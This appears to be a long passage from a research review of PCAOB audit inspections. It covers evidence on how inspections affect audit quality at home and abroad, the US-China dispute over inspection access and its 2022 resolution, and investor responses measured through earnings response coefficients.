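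Of these inspectors, 78 percent said that auditors frequently or very frequently changed their audit procedures because of inspections. For the specific responses, the shares were:

| Response by auditors | Inspectors who see it frequently or very frequently |
|---|---|
| More documentation | 86% |
| Firm-wide training | 83% |
| More testing | 64% |
| Closer scrutiny of managers' estimates | 64% |
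| Changes to the firm's review of audit quality | 62% |
| Removing weaker partners from public-company audits | 39% |
| Changes to partners' pay | 30% |

Training and changes to quality reviews also apply to audits that are not inspected, so the survey supports the learning mechanism. But the most common responses also take the least effort. More documentation does not necessarily make the accounts more reliable, and PCAOB staff found that training alone rarely fixed a recurring fault. Taking a partner off public-company audits is a much more serious step, yet two in five inspectors see it often.

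Inspectors have a reason to think well of inspections, so Hanlon and Shroff checked the inspectors' answers against companies' abnormal accruals. Inspections reduced these accruals more in countries where inspectors reported more testing, closer scrutiny of estimates and the removal of weaker partners. This makes it less likely that the answers only reflected the inspectors' bias, though with only 20 regulators a few unusual countries could affect the result. More documentation and training were also associated with lower accruals, perhaps because the same firms made all these changes at once.

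Eighty percent of inspectors agreed that auditors respond to inspections because they want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74 percent agreed that auditors want to avoid enforcement and fines. In the four countries whose oversight most resembles the PCAOB's (the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Norway), the figures were 90 and 81 percent. Most countries forbid their regulators to publish findings about named firms, so many regulators lack a tool that their own inspectors rate highly. Inspectors also thought they had more authority than the peer reviewers they replaced.

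Inspectors seemed to have weak incentives to find faults. They said that finding more did little for their promotion or their job prospects elsewhere, and most had taken the job for its hours and out of interest in auditing. Audit quality was more likely to improve after inspections began if the regulator formally evaluated its inspections.

When auditors fail to respond, 57 percent of inspectors think it is because they regard the mistake as a one-off. In the four countries with PCAOB-style oversight, 68 percent think so. Many inspectors also believe that auditors care more about keeping fees low than about raising quality. An auditor who regards a mistake as a one-off may correct that audit without changing the others.

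## Foreign auditors with and without inspection

Some foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, which gave researchers a group of auditors who were subject to the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not to inspection.

A firm in Frankfurt that audits a company listed in New York must register with the PCAOB and accept inspection on the same terms as a firm in Chicago. According to Song's doctoral dissertation, *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality* (2012), Congress allowed the board to exempt foreign firms if the SEC agreed, but the board chose not to. The PCAOB began inspecting foreign firms in 2005. Where a government refused to allow inspections, the local auditors stayed registered and their clients kept filing accounts with the SEC, but PCAOB inspectors could not examine the audit files.

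The refusals set up a natural experiment, in which an outside event splits similar subjects into two groups. For example, a Brazilian company and a German one might both be listed in New York and audited by local members of the same global network, but inspectors can visit only the Brazilian auditor. If the Brazilian company's audits then improve more than the German company's, inspection is a likely reason.

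Comparing countries that allow PCAOB inspections with countries that block them can also capture deterrence, which U.S. studies mostly miss. Auditors in countries that block inspections have less reason to fear one. They may still prepare in case their government later allows inspections, so the difference between the two groups could understate the effect of inspection.

### Which governments refused, and when they gave way

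Governments that refused PCAOB inspections cited national law and sovereignty. Song gives three examples. French criminal law forbids handing over documents for use as evidence in foreign court proceedings. People can face criminal penalties under China's state-secrecy laws for giving foreigners information about Chinese companies. The Dutch financial regulator said its national law tightly restricted the sharing of confidential information. These reasons have little to do with the quality of the countries' auditors, which makes the comparison between inspected and uninspected auditors more reliable. It would be much less reliable if governments had refused in order to hide bad audits.

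The PCAOB planned inspections in 27 foreign jurisdictions for 2009 and carried them out in 15. The other 12 were China and 11 European countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland. By the end of 2010 the number refusing inspection had grown to 16, according to IAS Plus' *PCAOB progress in international audit firm inspections* (2011). In May 2010 the PCAOB published a list of more than 400 companies whose auditors it could not inspect, to inform investors.

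Britain and Norway had allowed joint inspections in some earlier years. They stopped, Song writes, after the European Union complained that the PCAOB did not share audit information with other regulators. US law was part of the problem. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of financial regulation, allowed the PCAOB to exchange confidential information with its foreign counterparts under certain conditions, as Accounting Today's *PCAOB Strikes Deal with Denmark for Overseeing Audits* explains. Agreements followed, and the PCAOB lists the year of each first agreement. These are the dates for countries that had kept inspectors out:

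| First agreement | Countries |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland |
| 2012 | Germany, Spain |
| 2013 | Finland, France |
| 2014 | Denmark, Sweden |
| 2015 | Greece, Hungary, Luxembourg |
| 2016 | Italy |
| 2017 | Ireland |
| 2021 | Belgium |
| 2022 | China |

Once Belgium had signed an agreement, the PCAOB could inspect every European firm that audits companies listed in the United States, and China was the only country still refusing inspections. Agreements can also lapse, as France's did in 2019, according to The Accountant. The two regulators did not renew it until 2021.

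The date of an agreement is only a rough guide to when inspectors gained access. By the end of 2024, the PCAOB had carried out inspections in 58 foreign jurisdictions, including India, which is not on its list of agreements. Some first inspections were late because the PCAOB had fallen behind schedule, not because a government refused access. A researcher who mistakes these delays for refusals will put some auditors in the wrong group, which usually makes a real effect look smaller.

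### The effect of access

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality*, Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more going-concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses in their clients' internal controls. Their clients also did less earnings management, which means choosing accounting estimates to make profits look better.

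Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups of auditors before the PCAOB began its work. Without this check, the result could simply mean that auditors in countries that allow inspections had always been stricter. The comparison still assumes that the groups would have stayed alike without inspections, which the check cannot prove.

The check is also only as good as its power to detect a difference. Going-concern opinions are rare. Suppose each group contained 500 annual audits before inspections began, and about 4 percent of them ended in a warning. The standard error of the difference between the groups would be

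√[2 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 500] ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

With samples of that size, a researcher would miss a true 2-point gap more than half the time. Lamoreaux found no difference on several measures, which is more reassuring than finding none on a single measure.

Allowing the PCAOB to inspect foreign auditors improved their audits, whether or not their country had its own audit regulator. PCAOB oversight therefore seems to improve audits even where local regulators already inspect auditors.

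An auditor in a country that gives the PCAOB access may still wait three years or more for a first inspection. *Blind Spots*, an early version of Lamoreaux's study, describes access as "akin to the threat of inspection". The study's result is therefore some of the best available evidence of deterrence, although it may also reflect what auditors learned from the inspections that did take place.

### From a possible inspection to an actual one

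If the threat of inspection explained all of the improvement in audit quality, quality should not improve further when inspectors arrive. Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017) tested this in *PCAOB International Inspections and Audit Quality* by following foreign companies listed in the United States through their auditors' first inspections. They compared these companies with others in the same countries that either had no US listing or used auditors the PCAOB had not inspected.

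Abnormal accruals fell after the inspection, relative to the comparison companies. Value relevance, which is how well a company's accounting figures explain its share price, rose after the inspection report came out. A closer fit suggests that investors find the figures more informative. Inspections therefore seem to have an effect beyond the threat of inspection.

The improvement was about the same whether or not inspectors reported deficiencies. This is puzzling because Aobdia found that American audits improved after a finding and got worse after a clean result. Foreign firms may have changed their methods while preparing for their first inspection, or learned from inspectors' questions that never led to a published finding. Something other than inspection may also have improved their audits around the same time. The result counts against regression to the mean, which would have made the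 two groups improve by different amounts.

In some countries the PCAOB inspects jointly with the local regulator. Local inspectors know the country's law and business habits, which should help, but a joint inspection may also be a political compromise that limits what the PCAOB can do. Krishnan and colleagues found that accruals fell more after joint inspections, while value relevance rose more after inspections the PCAOB carried out alone, so the study does not establish which arrangement is better.

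Song's dissertation, an earlier study by one of the three researchers, gives more detail about where the gains occurred, using 174 reports of first inspections. Clients' accruals fell and value relevance rose after the inspections. The evidence from going-concern opinions was weaker, because these became more common among the companies closest to bankruptcy but not in a broader group of companies with losses or negative cash flow.

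The gains were mostly limited to clients of the Big Four's foreign affiliates and to common-law countries such as Australia and Canada, although this did not hold for every measure. Song suggests that these auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If so, inspection may work best where auditors already have other reasons to be careful, and the average effect across all countries would be of little use in predicting the effect where courts are weak.

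### Clients that inspectors could not choose

PCAOB inspectors may examine a foreign firm's audits of companies registered with the SEC, but not its audits of purely local companies. A German auditor with one SEC-registered client and 200 local ones knows that the inspectors can't examine the 200 local audits. If those audits also improve, the firm must have changed more than the work it expects inspectors to read.

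Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, tested whether inspections of foreign auditors also improved their audits of companies without a US listing, using companies in 55 countries. They found that audit quality rose after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection.

An earlier version, which Raman (2015) presented at a seminar, includes a test of whether better auditors simply choose to register with the PCAOB. Registered auditors did better work for their local clients than unregistered ones, but only in countries that allowed inspections. If the difference were only due to better auditors choosing to register, it should also have appeared in countries that did not allow inspections.

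These spillovers are better evidence of learning than the extra hours Aobdia observed on a partner's other clients, because those clients' audits could also have been inspected. Here the auditor has no direct reason to fear inspection. The most likely explanation is that firms use the same training and procedures for all their audits, since keeping two standards in one office would be awkward.

*Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff 2015), mainly a study of how companies borrow and invest, reports a similar result using a different method. The accruals of local companies became more reliable after the PCAOB inspected their auditor. They did not improve further when the inspection report was published, on average 863 days after the inspection ended. So the auditors improved well before the public could read the report, although they may have been trying to keep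 criticism out of it or preparing for the next inspection.

### Differences between open and closed countries

The auditors on the 2010 list, whom the PCAOB could not inspect, were in China, Hong Kong, Switzerland and 18 EU countries. These places had different courts, accounting practices and economies from many of the countries that allowed inspections, so a shock that hit only Europe or China could be mistaken for an effect of inspection access.

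Song matched 402 of the listed companies with companies in open countries and found that the listed ones had higher accruals and fewer going-concern opinions when in distress. A government decides on access for all its auditors at once, and the 402 companies came from at most 21 places, so their results are not 402 independent pieces of evidence. The comparison also starts in 2005, after the PCAOB had begun its work, so it cannot show whether the gap was there before. Lamoreaux's study is the stronger of the two because he checked the earlier period.

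Shroff compared companies within the same country to avoid differences between countries. One group had auditors that the PCAOB inspected, and the other had auditors with no SEC-registered clients. The sample included only companies that kept the same auditor throughout, so switching to a better auditor could not produce the result. The statistical model also controlled for anything that affected a whole industry in one country in a given year, such as a downturn among Japanese carmakers. Because the PCAOB inspected different auditors in different years, a single event is unlikely to explain the improvement.

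The remaining concern is that the auditors themselves differ. A firm with US-listed clients is probably larger and better connected abroad than one without, and may have been modernising anyway. But this would explain Shroff's result only if firms first inspected in different years each modernised at about the time of their own first inspection, which seems unlikely unless the inspections prompted it.

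However, Shroff's design cannot make the estimate of deterrence reliable. PCAOB access applies to a whole country, so no comparison within a country can isolate its effect. The evidence that an actual inspection improves audits is therefore stronger than the evidence that the possibility of one does.

### Access and other reforms

Other reforms overlapped with the differences in PCAOB access. In 2005, the year the PCAOB started to inspect foreign firms, the European Union began requiring listed companies to use international accounting standards. Most of the countries closed to PCAOB inspectors were EU members. New accounting rules can change measured accruals even if auditors do nothing differently, so they could have made the closed group look better or worse. In 2006 the EU also required its members to set up public oversight of auditors. If that improved European audits, it would have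 narrowed the gap with open countries and hidden part of the PCAOB's effect.

Lamoreaux accounted for local oversight by separately examining countries with and without their own audit regulator. This addresses changes in audit regulation fairly well, but it addresses other changes less well, since whether a country has a regulator doesn't show whether its accounting rules or court enforcement changed. The later openings may be easier to interpret because Dodd-Frank removed one obstacle for many countries at once, for reasons unrelated to their auditors. However, each government still chose when to sign an agreement, and one that was tightening its own supervision may have been readier to do so.

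If inspection works in general, audits should also improve when other countries set up their own inspectorates. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen, Lamoreaux and others, 2026), a difference-in-differences study covering 20 years, finds modest evidence that new oversight boards improved audits, but the results change with the measure of audit quality and the research design.

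This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, because most studies of access and first inspections also rely on a few proxies. Hanlon and Shroff's *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* followed the method of an earlier draft of this work, and its favourable result is based on abnormal accruals alone. Seeing only that measure would leave a reader more confident than seeing all of them.

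The timing of new boards also makes their effect harder to measure. Vanstraelen and co-authors find that countries set them up sooner if they had strong institutions, a civil-law tradition and a lot of media attention to audit quality. Press coverage of audit scandals may lead auditors to do better work before inspections begin. Researchers who compare early and late adopters could then attribute to the new board an improvement that the coverage caused.

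Differences between boards may also matter. Amsterdam Business School (2026), where some of the research took place, describes the links between audit quality and a board's enforcement powers, structure and disclosure of findings as mixed but suggestive. Unlike the PCAOB, most national boards cannot publish findings about named firms, so the PCAOB's results abroad may be a poor guide to what a weaker board would achieve.

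### More warnings and better warnings

Two of Lamoreaux's three measures count warnings, and auditors who fear blame can warn too readily.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 struggling companies will fail within a year. Auditors warn about 100 companies, and 50 of those fail, so the other 50 failures are among the 900 companies that received no warning. After inspections begin, auditors warn about 150. If they choose the extra 50 at random from the 900, only about 3 of them will fail, and the other 47 will have to explain a false alarm to their lenders. If the auditors have become better at judging risk, perhaps 25 of the extra 50 will fail. Auditors issue 150 warnings in both cases, so the number of warnings alone can't show whether their judgment has improved.

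In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, an early paper based on PCAOB data, Aobdia found that audits ending in a going-concern opinion were more likely to have Part I findings. He calls this a disclaimer effect. An auditor who has already warned investors may feel protected and do less work on the rest of the accounts. Struggling companies may also be harder to audit. Either way, a rise in going-concern opinions alone is weak evidence of better audits.

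Lamoreaux found less earnings management among the auditors' clients as well as more warnings. Nervous auditors might issue more warnings without doing better work, but that would not obviously reduce their clients' earnings management. Krishnan and colleagues' results on accruals and share prices do not depend on warnings either. Nervousness is harder to rule out as the reason auditors reported more control weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox checked American auditors' warnings against later restatements, and the same check abroad would show whether the additional warnings were deserved.

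Restatements provide some evidence here. *Foreign Operations and Audit Quality of U.S. Multinational Corporations* (Chang, Fan and Hong, 2020) studied American companies with foreign subsidiaries. The US auditor signs the opinion for the whole group but relies on local auditors to check the subsidiaries. Where inspectors cannot visit, the local auditor has less reason to be thorough, and the US auditor has less reason to worry that inspectors will criticise its review of the local work.

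The study covers 9,352 annual accounts from 2006 to 2014. For each company, the researchers calculated what share of the foreign countries it operated in barred the PCAOB. When that share rose from the bottom quarter of the sample to the top quarter, the chance of a later restatement rose by 0.92 percentage points, compared with an average of about 11.4 percent. The effect is small, as one would expect, because the subsidiaries in closed countries are often a small part of the group.

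Companies that operate in closed countries may also have accounts that are harder to get right. Chang and colleagues controlled for the number of countries a company operated in, its foreign sales, and those countries' wealth and legal systems. The link was stronger for companies that earned more of their sales abroad, as expected if foreign audit work is the cause. But they compared companies with different operations, which is less convincing than comparing the same auditors before and after a country opens. Audit quality was lowest where a closed country also lacked strong local oversight, which suggests that a good national regulator can partly make up for the PCAOB's absence.

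## China's refusal of access and the 2022 agreement

China kept PCAOB inspectors out for longer than any other country. It agreed to give them access in 2022, after the United States threatened to ban trading in the shares of Chinese companies.

### Two laws in conflict

US law required a Beijing audit firm with a client listed in New York to open its files to the PCAOB, but Chinese law treated some of the contents as possible state secrets and barred the firm from sending audit papers abroad without official approval. Because the state owns much of Chinese industry, an ordinary audit file on an oil company or a bank might well contain something an official would call secret, and the firm could not be sure in advance which pages those were.

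The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) traces part of the access problem to 2009, when the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that kept audit papers on the mainland and gave Chinese officials the leading role in any inspection there. The PCAOB and the SEC sent a delegation to negotiate in 2011. The PCAOB's chairman at the time called the meeting the start of "accelerated efforts", according to the Journal of Accountancy, but inspectors did not get access for another eleven years.

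In December 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the Big Four and BDO, which had refused to hand over papers it wanted for fraud investigations. The firms replied that Chinese law prevented them from complying. In January 2014 an SEC administrative judge rejected that defence because the firms had known of the conflict when they took on US-listed clients, and barred the four largest from auditing such clients for six months. The firms appealed, so the ban never took effect. In February 2015 the four settled for $500,000 each and agreed to procedures for supplying papers in future.

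In May 2013, the PCAOB signed a memorandum with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. The agreement let the PCAOB request papers relevant to a particular investigation but gave it no right to inspect. Inspectors can open files that nobody has complained about, but investigators normally need some reason to suspect an audit before requesting its file, so the memorandum did little to help the PCAOB discover bad audits.

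The PCAOB could also have revoked the Chinese firms' registration, but that would have hurt companies not involved in the dispute, including multinationals whose auditors rely on such firms to check their Chinese subsidiaries.

### Luckin Coffee and the new law

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented much of its revenue. The SEC later put the false sales at more than $300 million, and Luckin agreed to pay a $180 million penalty. The scandal made the lack of inspections a political issue in Washington, and the Senate passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act without opposition in May 2020.

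However, Luckin is a poor example of what inspection prevents. Most of the fabricated sales were from 2019, and Luckin's auditor, EY's Chinese affiliate, had not yet signed an opinion on that year's accounts, so inspectors would have had no finished audit of that year to review. EY said its own audit work had uncovered the false transactions.

China offered a compromise that summer. Nicodemus (2020) reported a Chinese proposal for a trial joint inspection of one state-owned company. Congress wanted much more than a trial, and the Act became law in December 2020. It works in three steps:

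1. The PCAOB determines that a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms there "completely". Partial access does not count.
2. Each year, the SEC identifies the companies whose accounts one of those firms has audited.
3. If the SEC identifies a company for enough years in a row, it bans trading in the company's shares on US markets.

The Act originally required three years without inspection access before a trading ban. The Senate voted in June 2021 to cut this to two, but the change became law only in December 2022. If the PCAOB had never reversed its December 2021 decision that it lacked access, the first bans could have come in 2023 under the two-year rule, instead of 2024 under the three-year rule.

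The Act targets the companies because the United States has no direct power over the Chinese government. A trading ban would also hurt the American shareholders the Act is meant to protect, so threatening a ban is more useful than imposing one. These shareholders might have to sell in a hurry, or accept a low offer from a controlling shareholder who wanted to take the company private.

The PCAOB made its first determinations on December 16, 2021, covering every audit firm headquartered in mainland China or Hong Kong. Goodwin's *SEC and PCAOB Prepare to Implement the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (2021) reports that 15 such firms signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion, in the 13 months to September 2021.

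### The agreement and how the PCAOB tested it

China began to change its position within months. In March 2022 the PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms, and in April the CSRC started helping it obtain documents. That same month China proposed easing its rule on foreign inspections, according to GlobalCapital's *The week in review*. On August 26 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry.

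PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), on the outcome, lists the three conditions that the PCAOB had set for complete access:

- It alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its staff see complete audit papers, with nothing removed, and can keep what they need.
- It can interview, and take testimony from, everyone involved in the audits.

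The PCAOB then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected KPMG's mainland firm, KPMG Huazhen, and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and deliberately chose types of audit that China had previously kept closed, including those of large state-owned companies. On the first day of fieldwork one firm disclosed new information, so inspectors added another audit. They also asked for two large transfers of documents, to check that they could take papers away as well as read them. According to the PCAOB, the Chinese authorities met both deadlines and withheld nothing.

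On December 15, 2022, the board withdrew its determinations. That removed the risk of a ban for about 170 Chinese companies, according to Yiu in the South China Morning Post.

Choosing the most sensitive files was a sensible test, since China could have allowed access to less sensitive ones without giving up anything important. But the test covered eight audits at two firms, at a time when Beijing had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, so it is good evidence of access in the autumn of 2022 but weaker evidence about later years. The CSRC also handled document requests and arranged for witnesses to appear, so the Chinese government may still be able to slow inspections later, even if the arrangement worked well at first.

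### What inspectors found

The PCAOB published both inspection reports in May 2023.

| | KPMG Huazhen | PwC Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| US-registered clients for which it signed the opinion | 30 | 3 |
| Audits in which it did part of the work | 77 | 27 |
| Audits inspected | 4 | 4 |
| Audits with Part I.A deficiencies | 4 | 3 |

Some of the faults were basic. PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) says the firm listed one client's bookkeeping entries that met the firm's criteria for possible fraud, then tested only some of them without a good reason for leaving out the rest. The firm also relied on a valuation from the year before for some of that client's long-term assets. PCAOB's *2022 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2023) says that in one audit the firm tested the prices behind certain revenue only by checking that they were below a permitted maximum, which would not detect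 wrong prices below that maximum.

Neither report lists an audit in which the inspection led the company to restate its accounts or the firm to revise its opinion on internal controls.

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the rates unacceptable. She also said that high rates were "not unexpected" in places the PCAOB was inspecting for the first time, and that the type and number of findings were consistent with other first inspections around the world. Her statement gave no figures for those inspections, so readers could not check the comparison.

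There is a figure for all firms. Ho, in *PCAOB Chair Williams*, reports an expected deficiency rate of 40 percent across the PCAOB's 2022 inspections. If each of the eight audits had a 40 percent chance of being deficient, independently of the others, the probability of finding at least seven deficient would be

8 × 0.4^7 × 0.6 + 0.4^8 ≈ 0.9 percent.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why seven of the eight audits failed. A better explanation is that inspectors deliberately chose difficult audits that no American inspector had been allowed to see. The faults also overlapped. Weak testing of computer systems undermined several parts of the same audit, and two audits at KPMG Huazhen shared one such fault. The results are good evidence of serious problems at both firms, but they cannot be used to estimate how often Chinese audits fail.

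### The penalties

Access also gave the PCAOB's investigators evidence and witnesses. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's Hong Kong firm $4 million and its mainland firm $3 million for failing to stop widespread sharing of answers to internal training tests. It also fined a smaller mainland firm, Shandong Haoxin, and four of its people a total of $940,000 in a case involving a false audit report. In March 2024 it penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm, according to a headline listed in Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026).

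The PwC cases concerned conduct from 2018 to 2020, before inspectors had access. They may deter other firms, but they provide no evidence about the quality of audits since then.

Enforcement has slowed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 66 audit-related actions against non-US firms from 2022 to 2025, more than half of all such actions in the PCAOB's history. But only five of the 33 actions the PCAOB finalised in 2025 against firms of any country came after Williams left in July. After January 2026, it issued no enforcement orders until July 21, when it sanctioned a small Hong Kong firm, Zhen Hui, and its managing partner. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) describes faults in six audits the firm did of three companies based in Hong Kong and China, including a failure to gather enough evidence for revenue.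 Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* reports that the PCAOB revoked the firm's registration, barred the partner and imposed a joint penalty of $60,000.

### How companies and investors responded

Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, left the New York Stock Exchange before inspectors arrived. They announced their plans to delist on August 12, 2022, two weeks before the agreement, citing reasons such as cost and low trading volume, but the timing suggests that the audit dispute played a part. If the companies with the most sensitive files were the most likely to leave, China conceded less than it seems when it later allowed access.

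Others changed auditors. The Act depends on where the audit firm is, so a Chinese company could escape a ban by hiring a firm in a country where the PCAOB could inspect auditors. The drug developer BeiGene, for example, moved from EY's Chinese firm to its American one in 2022. Switching does not necessarily improve the audit, because someone still has to check the inventory and bank balances in China, and the new auditor may hire local accountants to do it. The SEC's acting chief accountant warned that firms taking on such clients could face "special challenges" (Journal of Accountancy, *SEC to auditors*, 2022). In December 2025 the PCAOB sanctioned a US firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China, according to a PCAOB list of announcements.

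Shares of Chinese companies listed in both Hong Kong and the United States fell after the SEC introduced its delisting rules, according to GlobalCapital's *Chinese tech stocks fall as US delisting threat looms*. Investors could still trade these companies in Hong Kong, so the fall suggests that they valued the American listing itself or feared worse relations between China and the United States. Chinese markets rose sharply in November 2022 on news that inspectors had finished in Hong Kong, but The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends* notes that investors were also hoping for looser Covid restrictions.

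Even a clean price reaction would be hard to interpret. Suppose a share is worth $100 with an American listing and $80 without one. If investors put the chance of a ban at 50 percent, the share will trade at about $90. If successful inspections cut that chance to 20 percent, the price will rise to about $96, a gain of nearly 7 percent, even though investors have learned nothing new about the company's accounts. Gipper and colleagues' measure, the response of share prices to earnings news, would be a better test of audits because it depends less on the risk of a ban.

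### Access since 2023

The two firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 audited 40 percent of the relevant companies by market share, and Williams said the PCAOB was on track to reach 99 percent by the end of 2023.

The board must reconsider at least once a year whether it still has complete access. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no determinations in effect in December 2025. If the board determined in December 2026 that it no longer had complete access, the SEC could identify a company in 2027 and again in 2028, and the trading ban could follow in 2028.

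Some in Washington doubt that access is as complete as the PCAOB determined in 2022. In a July 2025 letter published by the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025), Scott and Representative John Moolenaar wrote that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access and withhold certain categories of information. The letter gives no example of a document that inspectors requested but did not receive, and the PCAOB's account of what happened in 2022 contradicts the letter's claim. But the PCAOB was judging its own success, and outsiders cannot see its exchanges with the Chinese authorities.

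SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators in February 2026 that Chinese oversight would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026) describes suspicions that China may be "gaming" the agreement.

In October Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, spent four days in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that he watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice finance minister in Beijing. It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB. According to Caixin, the American side repeated that it does not lower its standards for inspections in China. The 2022 teams had worked only in Hong Kong, but four years after the agreement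 inspectors were working on the mainland.

### Whether Chinese audits have improved

China very probably gave access to the audit files because of the threat of a trading ban. A decade of negotiation and litigation had failed, but China agreed within nine months of the first determinations. It had offered less in 2020, when the threat was still a bill in Congress. Other motives may have helped, such as a wish to keep foreign capital coming in during a weak year for the Chinese economy, but that wish is why the threat was effective.

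It is much harder to tell whether audits in China are better as a result. Lamoreaux's comparison of open and closed countries suggests they should be. Song found the gains from first inspections mostly in common-law countries, so one might expect more improvement in Hong Kong than on the mainland.

The inspection results cannot show whether inspections have raised audit quality at these firms. If their deficiency rate has fallen since 2022, part of the fall will be because inspectors chose unusually difficult audits in the first year. The PCAOB's published rates for non-US firms also combine China with dozens of other countries.

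It is hard to isolate the effect of inspections by comparing companies' accounts before and after the agreement. Every Chinese auditor became open to inspection at once, in the year before China abandoned its Covid restrictions and during a property slump, either of which could change restatements or accruals. Companies that left US exchanges or switched auditors are missing from the later group. Auditors had also known since 2020 that inspectors might come, so some may have improved their work early. Researchers could reduce these problems by following companies that kept their US listing and their auditor, and comparing them with similar companies listed only in China. Even then, if Chinese auditors use the same methods for all their clients, those companies' audits would improve too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

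## Whether clients and investors learn anything from inspections

Inspections might make investors trust audited accounts more in general, because they know someone now checks the auditors, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The published reports might also help investors and companies tell better audit firms from worse ones, but the evidence for this is mixed, and most of it comes from small firms.

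### How strongly share prices respond to earnings news

Gipper and colleagues measured trust with the earnings response coefficient, which is how far a share price moves for a given surprise in a company's profits. The surprise is the gap between earnings per share and the median analyst forecast. The price movement is measured over the three days around the announcement, minus the market's movement.

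Suppose a share trades at $50 and analysts expect earnings of $3.00 a share, but the company announces $3.50. That 50-cent surprise is 1 percent of the share price. Before inspections, a surprise of this size moved the average American company's share price by 3.7 percent, which would take this share to $51.85. Afterwards, it moved the price by about 4.4 percent, which would take the share to $52.20. The price rises by more than 50 cents because investors expect some of the extra profit to recur.

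A disappointing result would push the price down further too, so a higher coefficient is not good news for every shareholder. It means that investors take the reported figure more seriously. In a simple model, they treat each surprise as a mixture of real news and error, and the fraction they believe is

V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of the real news and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose a completely reliable surprise of 1 percent would move the price by 5 percent. A response of 3.7 percent would then mean that investors believed 74 percent of the surprise, and a response of 4.4 percent would mean that they believed 88 percent.

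The study relies on the staggered start of inspections. The PCAOB carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and full ones from 2004, and the firms' clients end their financial years in different months. Inspectors finished their first full fieldwork at Deloitte in November 2004, so the researchers counted a Deloitte client's accounts for the year to December 2004 as affected and another's for the year to June 2004 as unaffected. They also repeated the analysis using the date the PCAOB published its report.

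This timing would be much less useful with share prices alone, because they can jump as soon as Congress passes a law. Investors' response to an earnings announcement should change only when they trust its figures.

Among clients of the large firms, the coefficient rose little after the limited inspections but clearly after the full ones. Gipper and colleagues pooled the two rounds, matched American companies with foreign ones of similar size and market risk, and found an increase of 19.5 percent. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before inspections began. As the researchers expected, the increase came mainly from profitable companies, because investors tend to regard losses as temporary and react little to their exact size.

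### Other explanations for the increase

Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act cannot easily explain a difference between American companies and the foreign companies in the comparison group. The Act also required executives to certify their companies' accounts and audit committees to be independent of management. These rules could have made investors more trusting, but they took effect at the same time for both groups.

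The auditor's opinion on ICFR is a more serious rival explanation, because larger American companies needed one from November 2004 and foreign companies only from 2006 or 2007. Companies worth less than about $75 million were exempt. If these opinions had caused the increase, it should have been smaller at the exempt companies. The coefficient rose by 1.14 at the exempt companies and by 0.87 at the larger ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

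The increase probably didn't come from companies voluntarily improving their accounts after Enron. Former clients of Arthur Andersen had the most reason to do so, but the increase was, if anything, smaller among them than among other companies. Changes in analysts' forecasts and in companies' own profit guidance did not explain the result either.

In the comparison among small audit firms, which is less exposed to the other rules, the clients' coefficient also rose, by about 28 percent. This estimate uses only 1,338 annual observations, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for each company's average price movement around its announcements. They suggest this happened because too few companies appeared in the data both before and after their auditor's inspection.

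Trading volume supports the main result, since investors have more reason to trade on accounts they believe. After inspections of the large audit firms began, abnormal trading around the filing of a company's annual report rose by 14.6 percent relative to the comparison group.

Of the three researchers, Gipper was a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz was an economic adviser there. The PCAOB did not fund the study, and other researchers can repeat it because it uses only publicly available data.

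Inspections probably did make investors trust American accounts more. But the coefficient measures what investors believe, and the existence of a new regulator could have reassured them even if audits improved less than they thought. Gipper and colleagues compare inspections with the old system of peer review, and they point out that a thoroughly reformed version of that system might have raised trust too. They do not weigh the benefit of inspections against the cost.

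### Do companies change auditors after a bad report?

Inspections can make investors trust audits in general more without showing them which audit firm is best. If inspection reports help companies choose an auditor, clients should move from firms with bad reports to firms with good ones.

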